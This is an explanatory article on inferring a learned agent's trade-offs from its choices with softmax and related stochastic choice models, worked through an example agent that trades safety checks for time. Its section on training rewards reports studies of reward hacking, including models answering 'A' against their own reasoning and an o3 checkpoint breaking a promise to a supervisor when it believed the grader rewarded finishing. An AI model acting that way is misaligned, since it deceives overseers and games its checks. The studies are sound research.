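# Predicting a learned agent's trade-offs from its choices: softmax and other stochastic choice models

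## What it means to predict an agent's trade-offs

A learned agent is an AI system that got its way of choosing actions from training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Such agents book hotels, write and test software, and navigate games. Much of this work involves trade-offs. For example, an agent may check less if it finishes sooner, or end up with a worse hotel room if it spends less. Speed, safety, money and another party's payoff are all objectives, meaning things an agent's choices can favour more or less of.

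Predicting an agent's trade-offs means working out beforehand how it will settle conflicts between objectives. The usual method is to collect choices the agent has already made, fit a simple mathematical model to them, and use the model to calculate how likely the agent is to pick each option in a choice it has not yet faced. These models are much older than the learned agents they are now applied to. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) recounts that researchers first used them to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart, and later how people choose between ways of getting around a city.

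### Training produces a policy

Many current agents are built around a large language model. The model alone only generates text. *Choice via AI* (2026) uses "agent" only for a system that turns a person's intent into steps in the real world, and so makes choices.

Training produces a policy, a mapping from the agent's situation to the probabilities of its possible actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is its next output. Zeng and colleagues write the policy as π(y | x; θ), the probability of output y given input x, where θ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

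Training sets θ in stages. Pre-training on a large amount of text raises the probability of whichever token actually comes next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same for answers written by experts. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a scoring model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust θ so that the outputs score higher. Nobody enters how many minutes a safety check is worth at any stage. If the finished agent has such a rate, it is spread across θ. The same is true of much smaller agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents with 4.8 million parameters each to walk through mazes to coloured shapes, and no parameter is labelled anything like "value of a red cross".

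One response is to study the network's internals, and the other is to infer the agent's preferences from its choices, as economists do with people. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) notes that this method, called revealed preference analysis, doesn't look at processes in the brain, and applies it to choices an AI makes on somebody's behalf.

### Why the training reward does not answer the question

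The reward function used to train an agent may not reveal the agent's trade-off, even though the designers wrote that function. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-known argument against inferring an agent's trade-offs from its reward function. Reward is an input to the update rule, which strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, whether or not they were about reward. If a trainer presses a reward button each time an agent puts trash in a can, the agent will probably develop a tendency to collect trash. If the agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching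 the goal. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, but these include some of the most widely used methods.

The red-object problem is easy to produce. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which it was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

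In a similar experiment, described in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics in which the right answer was always option A, so every reward was correct. On questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B then chose A 94% of the time instead of 26%, and its accuracy was 31% instead of 82%. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and picked A anyway. Others, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly learned the mathematics. The same reward function therefore left different models with different habits.

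The order of training also matters. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents on one object and then on another. After the second round, features of the first object still attracted the agents, even when the second reward function gave no reward for them. Someone who knew only the latest reward function would not have predicted this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found evidence on the other side. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its automatic grader rewards. They gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that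 rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

So some agents do come to pursue what they believe earns reward, which fits poorly with Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. Even so, the reward function gives only a reasonable first guess about an agent's trade-offs, and that guess still has to be checked against the agent's choices. The late checkpoint's choices depended on its beliefs about a grader, and those beliefs can be false or can change. Such an agent behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

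### Utility, exchange rates and the running example

A utility function gives each outcome a number such that the agent tends to choose outcomes with higher numbers. The classical definition requires the agent always to prefer the outcome with the higher number, which is possible only if its preferences cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. The looser definition allows for real agents, including language models, which often respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. The numbers summarise the agent's choices, though they may do so badly for some agents, and they need not exist anywhere inside the agent.

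Take an agent whose job includes safety checks and which can save time by skipping some of them. Suppose its choices fit this rule:

value = 0.1 × (minutes saved) − 1.0 × (checks skipped)

Doing the whole job properly has value 0. The exchange rate is how much of one objective the agent gives up for one unit of another at the point of indifference, and here it is 1.0 / 0.1 = 10 minutes per check. The agent leans towards skipping a check if that saves 12 minutes, and towards running it if skipping saves only 8. This rate describes what the agent does, even if the people who built it wanted a check to count for an hour and wrote a reward function with that rate in it.

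So far each choice leads straight to its outcome. Often it doesn't, and then the relevant number is the action value: the total utility expected from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards. Suppose that skipping a check to save 8 minutes also leaves a one-in-ten chance of a fault that will take 20 minutes to repair. The immediate value is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The expected repair costs another 2 minutes, or 0.2, and the action value of skipping comes to −0.4. The policy has to be part of the definition because an agent that would catch the fault at the next step loses less than one that would let it through. (Reinforcement learning textbooks write action values as Q and usually add up reward. For describing what a trained agent's choices favour, the thing to add up is utility.)

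### From values to probabilities

The softmax is a choice rule in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(value divided by temperature). Written out, with V for value and T for temperature, the probability of option a is

P(a) = exp(V(a) / T) / [sum of exp(V(b) / T) over every option b on offer]

T is the choice temperature, the fitted amount of randomness in the agent's choices. (The decoding temperature that users set to make a language model's wording more or less random is a separate thing.) Researchers have several derivations of this formula from more basic assumptions about how choices come about, but its behaviour is easy to see without them. Divide the probability of option a by the probability of option b. The long sum cancels, leaving exp((V(a) − V(b)) / T). Now take the natural logarithm:

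ln [P(a) / P(b)] = (V(a) − V(b)) / T

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a against b, so under the softmax the log-odds equal the value gap divided by the temperature. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a menu (the set of options in one decision) has two entries. The agent can run the check, at value 0, or skip it and save 8 minutes, at value −0.2. This example leaves out repairs. At temperature 1, the log-odds of skipping are −0.2, the odds are exp(−0.2) = 0.82 to 1, and the probability is 0.82 / 1.82, or 45%. At temperature 0.1, the same gap gives log-odds of −2, odds of 0.135 to 1 and a probability of 12%. An agent that always takes the best option never skips this check. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example with the same odds of 0.135 to 1, in which an agent at temperature 1 chooses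 an action worth 2 less than another about 14% as often.

Other offers for the same check work out as follows.

| Minutes saved by skipping one check | Value gap | Skips at temperature 1 | Skips at temperature 0.1 | Always takes the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 38% | 1% | never skips |
| 8 | −0.2 | 45% | 12% | never skips |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% | indifferent |
| 12 | 0.2 | 55% | 88% | always skips |
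| 15 | 0.5 | 62% | 99% | always skips |

Both softmax columns pass through 50% at 10 minutes, the exchange rate. Temperature changes only how fast the probability moves on either side of that point. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies the rule to decisions by language models, uses precision, the inverse of temperature. At zero precision every option is equally likely, and as precision grows without limit the choices approach perfect optimisation. A single number covers everything in between, which partly explains the formula's popularity.

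### What a prediction contains

A prediction here is a probability for each option in a menu the agent has not yet seen. For example, a new menu might give the checking agent three options: run both checks, skip one and save 8 minutes, or skip both and save 24 minutes. Their values are 0, −0.2 and 0.4. The softmax predicts probabilities of 30%, 25% and 45% at temperature 1, and roughly 2%, 0.2% and 98% at temperature 0.1.

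Predicting the probability of each option is more useful than naming only the likeliest one. For the original 8-minute menu, the best guess is "runs the check" at either temperature. Over a thousand such menus, though, one agent skips about 450 checks and the other about 120, and anyone responsible for safety would want to know which agent they had. Probabilities also give the person fitting the model more information. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns an option 98% in one trial and 52% in another. The likeliest option is the same in both trials, but the log-odds are 3.9 and 0.08, so at a fixed temperature the first value gap is nearly fifty times the second.

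Predictions of this sort can work even when training gave no obvious reason to expect it. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each pair, and counted how often each agent reached one object, the other, or neither. The agents in this part of the study had trained with only one object in the maze at a time. The researchers gave each object a single score and turned differences in score into probabilities. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, though this figure doesn't measure how close the predicted probabilities were to the observed frequencies. The researchers did make that comparison for the more ambitious task of predicting an agent's choices from its training history alone.

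### A hotel booking

Not knowing an agent's exchange rate can cost money when the agent shops for someone. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that the 2026 holiday season was the first with widely available assistants, such as Meta's Muse, that can complete purchases themselves. The sums are small so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a figure of $20 million for orders that agents placed through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier.

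When a traveller asks an agent for a room in a certain neighbourhood under a certain price, several hotels usually qualify, and the agent's own trade-off between price and quality determines which one it picks. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured that trade-off for 28 language models, using 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five of the models mostly took whichever hotel came first in the list. For the others, Kireyev fitted a logit model, which for two options is the same as the softmax, and calculated the exchange rate between price and quality as a ratio of weights. At a nightly rate of $250, one extra point of review score was worth $107 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $1,071 to Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. Knowing a model's maker did little to predict its trade-off. The extra point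 was worth $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5.4 models. When Kireyev varied the format of the question, the dollar figures changed but the ranking of the models held up.

An agent may not follow the priorities it is given. In a test purchase from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the instructions set a limit of $140 and a minimum warranty, and told the agent to prioritise quality among the products that qualified. Two products qualified, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. From one purchase, we can't tell whether 14 points of quality were worth less than $17 to this agent despite its instructions, or whether it would usually have chosen correctly, perhaps nine times out of ten, and this was an exception.

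## Choosing a rule that turns values into choice probabilities

The softmax is one of several formulas that could turn an agent's values into choice probabilities. Any sensible rule makes better options more likely, but the rules differ in how often the agent picks an option much worse than the best one, and in how adding a new option changes the probabilities of the existing ones. Researchers have derived the softmax from three different starting points, each of which gives a condition under which the formula would hold for a real agent.

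### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom based on choice frequencies alone, which says that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If an agent picks x twice as often as y when they are the only options, it also picks x twice as often as y from a menu of ten. This property is now called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the softmax from it and one further condition, that every option has some chance of being chosen.

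Take any option z as a benchmark, and let the weight w(x) of each option x be the odds of x against z in a menu of just those two. The benchmark's own weight is 1. By the axiom, x keeps the same odds against z in every larger menu, and so does y, so the odds of x against y must be w(x) / w(y). By the axiom again, those odds also hold in menus that leave z out. The probabilities in a menu have to add up to 1, which leaves only one possibility:

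P(x) = w(x) / [sum of w(y) over every option y in the menu]

The weights are all positive, so each has a logarithm. Setting V(x) = T × ln w(x) gives the softmax.

Suppose that, for the earlier menu, we test each alternative separately against running both checks, and the agent skips one check 45% of the time and skips both 60% of the time. The odds are 0.82 and 1.49, which add up to 3.31 with the benchmark's 1. Dividing each number by that total gives 30% for running both, 25% for skipping one and 45% for skipping both. These predictions match the earlier ones, but they don't require assuming what a minute or a check is worth.

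The axiom guarantees that some set of numbers reproduces the choices. A fitted exchange rate depends on the separate assumption that each number is a weighted sum of minutes and checks.

### Gumbel noise

In a random utility model, the agent adds a random term to each option's fixed value and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a practical method for studying travel choices. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes a population whose tastes vary, so that the options' attributes determine a tipping point at which people switch from one option to another.

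Psychology and economics interpret the random term differently. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's work explains that psychologists considered individual choice itself random, while McFadden assumed each person chooses deterministically, for reasons the analyst can only partly observe. Both interpretations suit a trained agent, because some of its randomness comes from sampling its output and some from details of the prompt that the fitted model leaves out.

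The softmax follows if the random terms are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel term falls below c is exp(−exp(−c / T)), where T is the temperature. The term's standard deviation is about 1.28 × T, so a higher temperature means more noise.

Write w(a) for exp(V(a) / T). The total utility of option a, value plus noise, falls below some level u with probability exp(−w(a) × exp(−u / T)). For a to win, every rival has to fall below a's total. Because the noise terms are independent, the probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So the chance that all the rivals fall below u is exp(−R × exp(−u / T)), where R is the sum of the rivals' weights. In other words, the best of the rivals behaves just like a single option with weight R. What remains is to average over the levels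 that a's own total might take. With t standing for exp(−u / T), the average is

P(a) = integral from 0 to ∞ of w(a) × exp(−w(a) × t) × exp(−R × t) dt = w(a) / (w(a) + R)

which is the softmax.

The economists Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological justification for assuming Gumbel noise. They also cite proofs by McFadden and by Yellott that a random utility model produces the softmax only with this kind of noise. The assumption is therefore strong, and most people who make it do so because it simplifies the algebra.

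Language models are a partial exception because they choose each token by applying a softmax to internal scores called logits. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, scaled by the decoding temperature, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If a model has to answer with a single letter, A or B, its logits serve as V, and researchers can read them directly from open-weight models. But most agents write out reasoning before they act, so the probability of an action is an average of softmaxes, one for each piece of reasoning the agent might have written. Such an average generally violates Luce's axiom.

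### A cost of departing from a default

The softmax also appears if the agent chooses its probabilities directly and pays a price for moving them away from a default. Economists call models of this type perturbed utility, the subject of Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*. Let π0(a) be the default probability of option a. The agent picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

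[sum of π(a) × V(a)] − T × [sum of π(a) × ln(π(a) / π0(a))]

The left bracket is the expected value, and the right bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the agent follows its default.

At the best choice of π, moving a sliver of probability from one option to another can't improve the total. The marginal gain from extra probability on option a is V(a) − T × ln(π(a) / π0(a)) − T, so this quantity must be the same for every option. Rearranging, ln(π(a) / π0(a)) equals V(a) / T plus a constant, and therefore

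π(a) = π0(a) × exp(V(a) / T) / [sum of π0(b) × exp(V(b) / T) over every option b]

Zeng and colleagues give this formula and random utility as the two main ways to explain why a decision maker acts differently in the same situation. If the default gives every option the same probability, π0 cancels and the ordinary softmax remains. Otherwise, the log-odds have an extra term, the log-odds of the default.

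That term can badly distort a fitted exchange rate. Suppose the checking agent's default is to run a check 90% of the time, and its temperature is 1. If it is offered 12 minutes to skip one check, it skips about 12% of the time, compared with 55% under the plain softmax. It reaches even odds when the offer is 32 minutes. If every menu in the data involves exactly one check, a plain softmax will fit perfectly but give an exchange rate of 32 minutes per check, although the agent values a check at 10 minutes. At temperature 0.1, the agent reaches even odds at 12.2 minutes, so the distortion hardly matters.

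Such a default can come from training, since developers often penalise a language model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Matějka and McKay instead derive a default from a model in which the decision maker doesn't know what the options are worth and can investigate before choosing. Investigating reduces the decision maker's payoff in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions asked. The best strategy follows the formula above, with the payoff lost per unit of uncertainty removed in place of temperature. The default is the decision maker's average probability of choosing each option across all the situations it considers possible. When nothing distinguishes the options before the investigation starts, the default is uniform and the result is the ordinary softmax.

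A good softmax fit is weak evidence for any of these accounts. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention with other measures of information cost can reproduce the probabilities of any model that adds random terms to fixed values. Choices from one fixed menu can't separate the accounts, since their predictions differ mainly when the menu or the agent's prior information changes.

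### Rival rules and large mistakes

Thurstone's model uses normally distributed noise instead of the Gumbel noise in McFadden's model. With two options, the agent chooses the worse one with probability Φ(−gap / s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms.

Under epsilon-greedy, a cruder rule commonly used for exploration in reinforcement learning, the agent takes the best option except in a fixed share ε of decisions, when it picks at random from all the options. With two options and ε at 0.1, half of the random picks are the better option, so the agent takes the worse one 5% of the time.

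A lapse is a choice made at random, regardless of the options' values. In softmax with lapses, the agent follows the softmax rule for most decisions and picks uniformly at random for a small share of them. In a mixture model, the agent has several utility functions and may use a different one from one decision to the next.

To compare these rules, suppose the agent can save 10 minutes by skipping some number of checks. Skipping one leaves it indifferent, and each further check skipped widens the value gap by 1.0. The table gives the probability that it skips them. The softmax columns use temperature 1, and the normal noise has the same spread as the Gumbel noise. Lapses make up 2% of decisions. In the mixture, the agent uses its usual values 90% of the time and gives checks no weight in the other 10%.

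| Checks skipped to save 10 minutes | Value gap | Softmax | Normal noise | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax with 2% lapses | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 29% | 5% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 12% | 14% | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 5% | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 5% | 1.2% | 7.5% |

With two or three checks at stake, softmax, normal noise and softmax with lapses are nearly indistinguishable. With seven checks at stake, 10,000 decisions would include about 5 skips under normal noise, 25 under softmax, 124 under softmax with lapses, 500 under epsilon-greedy and 750 under the mixture. A researcher who tests an agent only on close decisions could pick any of several rules and misjudge how often the agent makes rare, serious mistakes by a factor of a hundred.

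The softmax and normal columns differ because their noise distributions have different tails. Each extra unit of value gap divides the odds of a mistake by a constant factor under the softmax, but by a factor that grows with the gap under normal noise.

Including a lapse rate also keeps a single odd choice from distorting the rest of the fit. At temperature 0.1, a plain softmax gives an agent about two chances in a billion of skipping three checks to save 10 minutes. If this happens even once in the data, perhaps because the agent misread the menu, the fitting procedure has to raise the temperature for every decision to make that one choice less improbable. With a 2% lapse rate, the choice has a probability of 1%, and the temperature can stay at 0.1. However, the model may then treat choices the agent made for a reason as lapses.

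The mixture is an example of that danger, because on the seven-check menu its extra skips look like a high lapse rate. Varying the time saved while holding the value gap at 6 distinguishes the two models. The mixture's skipping rate is about 5% when skipping 6 checks saves no time and about 10% when skipping 10 checks saves 40 minutes, because the part of the agent that ignores checks still responds to time saved. Under softmax with lapses, the rate is 1.2% in both cases.

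Under epsilon-greedy, an agent's choices show which option it prefers but not by how much, and even the preferred option is hard to identify when ε is large. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, study the same idea, which they call the tremble model, and observe that very frequent random picks can't reasonably count as mistakes. As random picks approach 100% of decisions, the agent behaves as if it were indifferent between all its options.

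### When one utility function is not enough

A mixture of utility functions can describe behaviour that no single one approximates. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a politician who flips a coin each day to decide whether to speak as a firm republican or a committed socialist. Each day's statements maximise some utility function, so a random utility model fits the behaviour, yet most people would call the politician inconsistent.

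Mixtures can also produce cycles. Suppose an agent ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worse in a third of its sessions, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two thirds of sessions. No fixed values can produce this pattern under a rule that makes the better of two options the more likely choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed two experiments with a total of 26 human subjects and found that 4 made cyclical choices of this kind that were still consistent with a random utility model.

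If a trained agent's choices come from a mixture, the agent may have no single exchange rate. Suppose half of its sessions trade a check for 5 minutes and half for 45. The average of 25 minutes doesn't describe any session, and the differences between sessions will appear as a high temperature in a softmax fitted to the pooled choices.

The most common version, the mixed logit, averages softmaxes over a distribution of weights. The Nobel Prize paper cites a result by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. However, its probabilities usually have no simple formula, so researchers have to estimate them by simulation.

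### Red buses and blue buses

When independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, a researcher can estimate the odds between two options from a small menu and reuse them in a large one. Heckman notes that the property also allows predictions about options that didn't exist when the data were collected, since the weights fitted to old options apply to the attributes of a new one.

Luce's axiom fails when options resemble each other, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In the best-known version of his objection, a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so is equally likely to take either bus. Luce's axiom requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely too, so each of the three options must have probability 1/3.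 Adding the blue bus therefore lowers the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas common sense suggests 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

An agent can easily have options like these. Suppose the checking agent is offered 10 minutes, which makes it indifferent between running the check and skipping it, and its tools let it skip either by leaving the check out or by starting it and cancelling at once. Under the softmax, the predicted probability of running the check drops from 50% to 33%. With nine equivalent ways to skip, it would be 10%.

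In general, k identical copies of an option have the same effect as a single copy worth T × ln k more. At temperature 1, having two copies instead of one adds 0.69 to the value of skipping, as much as another seven minutes saved. At temperature 0.1, it adds the equivalent of less than one minute. But with enough copies, even a fairly consistent agent is predicted to skip more often than not. At temperature 0.1, the agent takes an 8-minute offer to skip one check 12% of the time. Ten copies of that offer would raise the predicted chance of skipping to 58%, even though running the check is still the best option.

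The problem arises because the noise is independent across options, so switching from Gumbel to normal noise doesn't fix it. Three equally good options with independent normal noise are also each chosen a third of the time. Epsilon-greedy does better when one option is clearly best. With ε at 0.1, adding a duplicate of the worse option lowers the best option's share only from 95% to about 93%.

If Matějka and McKay's decision maker knows in advance that the two buses are equivalent, it avoids the problem by treating them as one option and dividing the bus's default probability between them. In the same model, adding a new option can make an old one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible in any random utility model. In their example, one action yields 1 in the good state of the world and 0 in the bad state, and another always yields 1/2. If the bad state is likely enough, the decision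 maker takes the sure 1/2 without investigating. Adding a gamble with a large gain in the bad state and an equally large loss in the good one makes it worthwhile to find out which state holds. When the state turns out to be good, the decision maker takes the first action, which it never chose before the gamble was added.

We need experiments to find out how real agents respond to added options. Buchanan and Foster found that even a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a language model preferred one of the other two over the other.

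### Repairs and what they cost

The standard repair is the nested logit, which groups similar options into nests. For one option on its own and two in a nest, the probability of the separate option is

P(1) = exp(V1 / T) / [exp(V1 / T) + (exp(V2 / ((1 − σ)T)) + exp(V3 / ((1 − σ)T)))^(1 − σ)]

The new parameter σ runs from 0 to 1 and roughly measures how correlated the noise terms of the two nested options are. When σ is 0, the formula is the ordinary softmax. When all three options have equal value, the car's share is 1 / (1 + 2^(1 − σ)), which is 33% at σ = 0, 41% at σ = 0.5 and 48% at σ = 0.9, and approaches 50% as σ approaches 1. If the nested options differ in value, the worse one has almost no effect on the probabilities when σ is close to 1, as one would expect of a slower bus on the same route.

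The nested logit still has an explicit formula, so it takes little compute, but someone has to choose the nests. This is easy for buses and harder for an AI agent, which may treat two actions as interchangeable when its developers see them as different, or the reverse. Luce's axiom also still holds inside each nest, so a duplicate added to a nest of dissimilar options draws probability from all of them, not just from the option it copies.

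Correlated normal noise doesn't require nests. In the version Heckman works through, the weights vary at random from one decision to the next, so the checking agent might care more about checks in one session than in another. Two ways of skipping the same check have the same attributes, so any change in the weights changes their values equally. If that is the only source of noise, adding the second way of skipping doesn't change the probability of running the check. If each option also has independent noise, part of the error returns.

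This flexibility makes the choice probabilities hard to compute. With three options, each probability is a double integral, and with ten it is a nine-dimensional integral. Heckman says this limits the model in practice when there are many choices. Simulation methods from the 1980s onwards have made larger problems manageable, but they are slower than a softmax and add sampling error.

A simpler fix is to merge obvious duplicates before fitting. If leaving out a check and cancelling it have the same consequences, the researcher can count both as "skipped" and treat the menu as having two entries. This works only for duplicates the researcher recognises.

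### Picking a rule for a given agent

For menus of two, other rules offer little improvement over the softmax. There is no third option to affect the odds, and normal noise gives almost the same curve except when the difference in value is large. For larger menus, a small experiment can help, in which the researcher starts with two options the agent is indifferent between and adds a copy of one. If the other option's share falls to a third, the ordinary softmax is adequate for that pair, even if the behaviour looks odd. If its share stays at a half, the copies are best treated as one option. A share of 41% would point to a nested logit with σ near 0.5.

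Changing the stakes tests a different part of the rule. The agent that skips one check for 8 minutes could also be offered 160 minutes for skipping 20 checks, the same trade on a larger scale. The value gap grows from 0.2 to 4, so under the softmax at temperature 1 the probability of skipping falls from 45% to 1.8%. Matějka and McKay's model predicts a similar drop, because larger payoffs justify more careful investigation, though a decision maker with a fixed capacity for attention would respond differently. Under epsilon-greedy, the probability is 5% in both cases. An agent that reacted only to the ratio of minutes to checks would still skip 45% of the time, and no rule with a fixed temperature would fit its choices.

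The softmax is also easier to fit. When value is a weighted sum of attributes, the likelihood of the data has a single peak, which ordinary statistical software finds quickly. Epsilon-greedy is harder to fit. If the agent has seen offers of 8 and 12 minutes and none in between, every exchange rate from 8 to 12 fits equally well. Mixtures need many repeated choices, preferably with a record of which ones came from the same session, or they will fit almost any data.

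It makes sense to start with a softmax and a small lapse term, and to include some menus in which one option is much worse than the other. If the agent still chooses the worse option at a steady rate when the gap is very wide, the lapse term will account for those choices. If the rate depends on what the worse option offers, a mixture is the more likely explanation, and fitting one is probably worth the extra data.

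## What choices can and cannot reveal about an agent's utility

Suppose we don't know the checking agent's weights and can only watch it choose. When skipping one check saves 8 minutes, it skips 45.0% of the time. When skipping saves 15 minutes, it skips 62.2% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.450 / 0.550) = −0.2 and ln(0.622 / 0.378) = 0.5, and under the softmax these are the value gaps divided by the temperature. With a for the weight on a minute and b for the weight on a check, both already divided by temperature, we have

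8a − b = −0.2

15a − b = 0.5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 7a = 0.7, so a is 0.1 and b is 1.0. The exchange rate is b / a, or 10 minutes per check. Neither menu offered 10 minutes, and we never saw the agent indifferent.

We can't recover the overall scale of the weights from choices. An agent with weights of 0.2 and 2.0 at temperature 2 would choose with the same probabilities, in every menu, as one with weights of 0.1 and 1.0 at temperature 1. This matters when comparing two agents, or one agent before and after further training. If the fitted weights go from 0.1 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 2.0, the agent may now care twice as much about both objectives, or it may care as much as before and choose at half the temperature. If they go to 0.1 and 2.0, the exchange rate has doubled to 20 minutes, which a change in temperature alone could not cause. Choices can therefore support the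 claim that an agent cares more about safety relative to speed, but not that it cares more about safety in absolute terms.

The menus also have to vary the ratio of minutes to checks. Had the offers been 8 minutes for one check and 16 minutes for two, both equations would have reduced to 8a − b = −0.2, and weights of 0.5 and 4.2 would fit as well as 0.1 and 1.0. Using one check in every menu causes the same problem that strong defaults caused earlier, because the fit counts a general reluctance to skip anything as part of b. An offer of 24 minutes for two checks would reveal this reluctance. The agent should accept 60% of the time if b is entirely about checks, but 69% of the time if 0.4 of the 1.0 is general reluctance.

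### Why random choice helps

An agent that always takes the best option never skips for 8 minutes and always skips for 15. We learn only that its exchange rate lies somewhere between. An offer of 11 minutes, which it would always accept, narrows the range to 8–11. More offers can narrow the range further, but we learn from each choice only which option is better, not by how much. If the agent always picks the same plan out of three, we don't even learn which of the other two it prefers. A softmax agent would sometimes pick each of them, and we could infer how far apart they are from the ratio of how often it picks each.

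Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. "Reward" here is the utility the agent's choices reflect at each step, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how little the choices of an agent that perfectly maximises its reward reveal about that reward. A reward of zero for everything fits any such agent, because every action is then optimal. So does any reward function that is positive for the actions the agent takes and zero for the rest.

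The randomness has to be moderate, though. At temperature 0.01, the log-odds of skipping the 8-minute offer are −20, so we would see roughly one skip in half a billion choices. Offers of 9.9 and 10.1 minutes would be informative for that agent, with skip rates of 27% and 73%. Mistakes that lose more utility also have to be rarer, which rules out epsilon-greedy agents.

### When consequences come later

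If an action affects what happens next, the softmax applies to action values, which add immediate and future utility. The log-odds therefore reveal differences between these totals, but not how much of each total is immediate.

The earlier agent's skipped checks lead to a repair one time in ten, which lowers its expected utility by 0.2 per skipped check. At temperature 1, its log-odds are −0.4 for the 8-minute offer and 0.3 for the 15-minute offer. A researcher who doesn't know about the repairs would solve the same two equations as before and get an exchange rate of 12 minutes per check, not 10. This rate would predict the agent's choices perfectly until faults became rarer. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume, as this researcher does, that the agent doesn't look ahead.

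Even when we know exactly how the environment works, an agent's choices may not reveal which step it dislikes. Suppose two agents can each save 12 minutes by skipping a check and must then release the work. Both gain 1.2 from the time saved. The skip-averse agent loses 1.0 when it skips, while the release-averse agent loses 1.0 when it releases unchecked work. The total is 0.2 for both, so both skip 55% of the time at temperature 1.

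The two reward functions differ by what researchers call potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with the current one. The potentials along a path cancel, except the one at the start and any at the end. The agent's choices don't affect the one at the start. In the example, γ is 1, and the potential is 1 for unchecked work and 0 for every other state, so skipping gains 1 and release loses 1.

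Cao and colleagues worked out how many reward functions fit a given policy. Their agent is a softmax chooser that also takes its own later randomness into account. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then gives the states those values and produces the observed choice probabilities π(a | s):

reward(s, a) = T × ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions in each, there are 50 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

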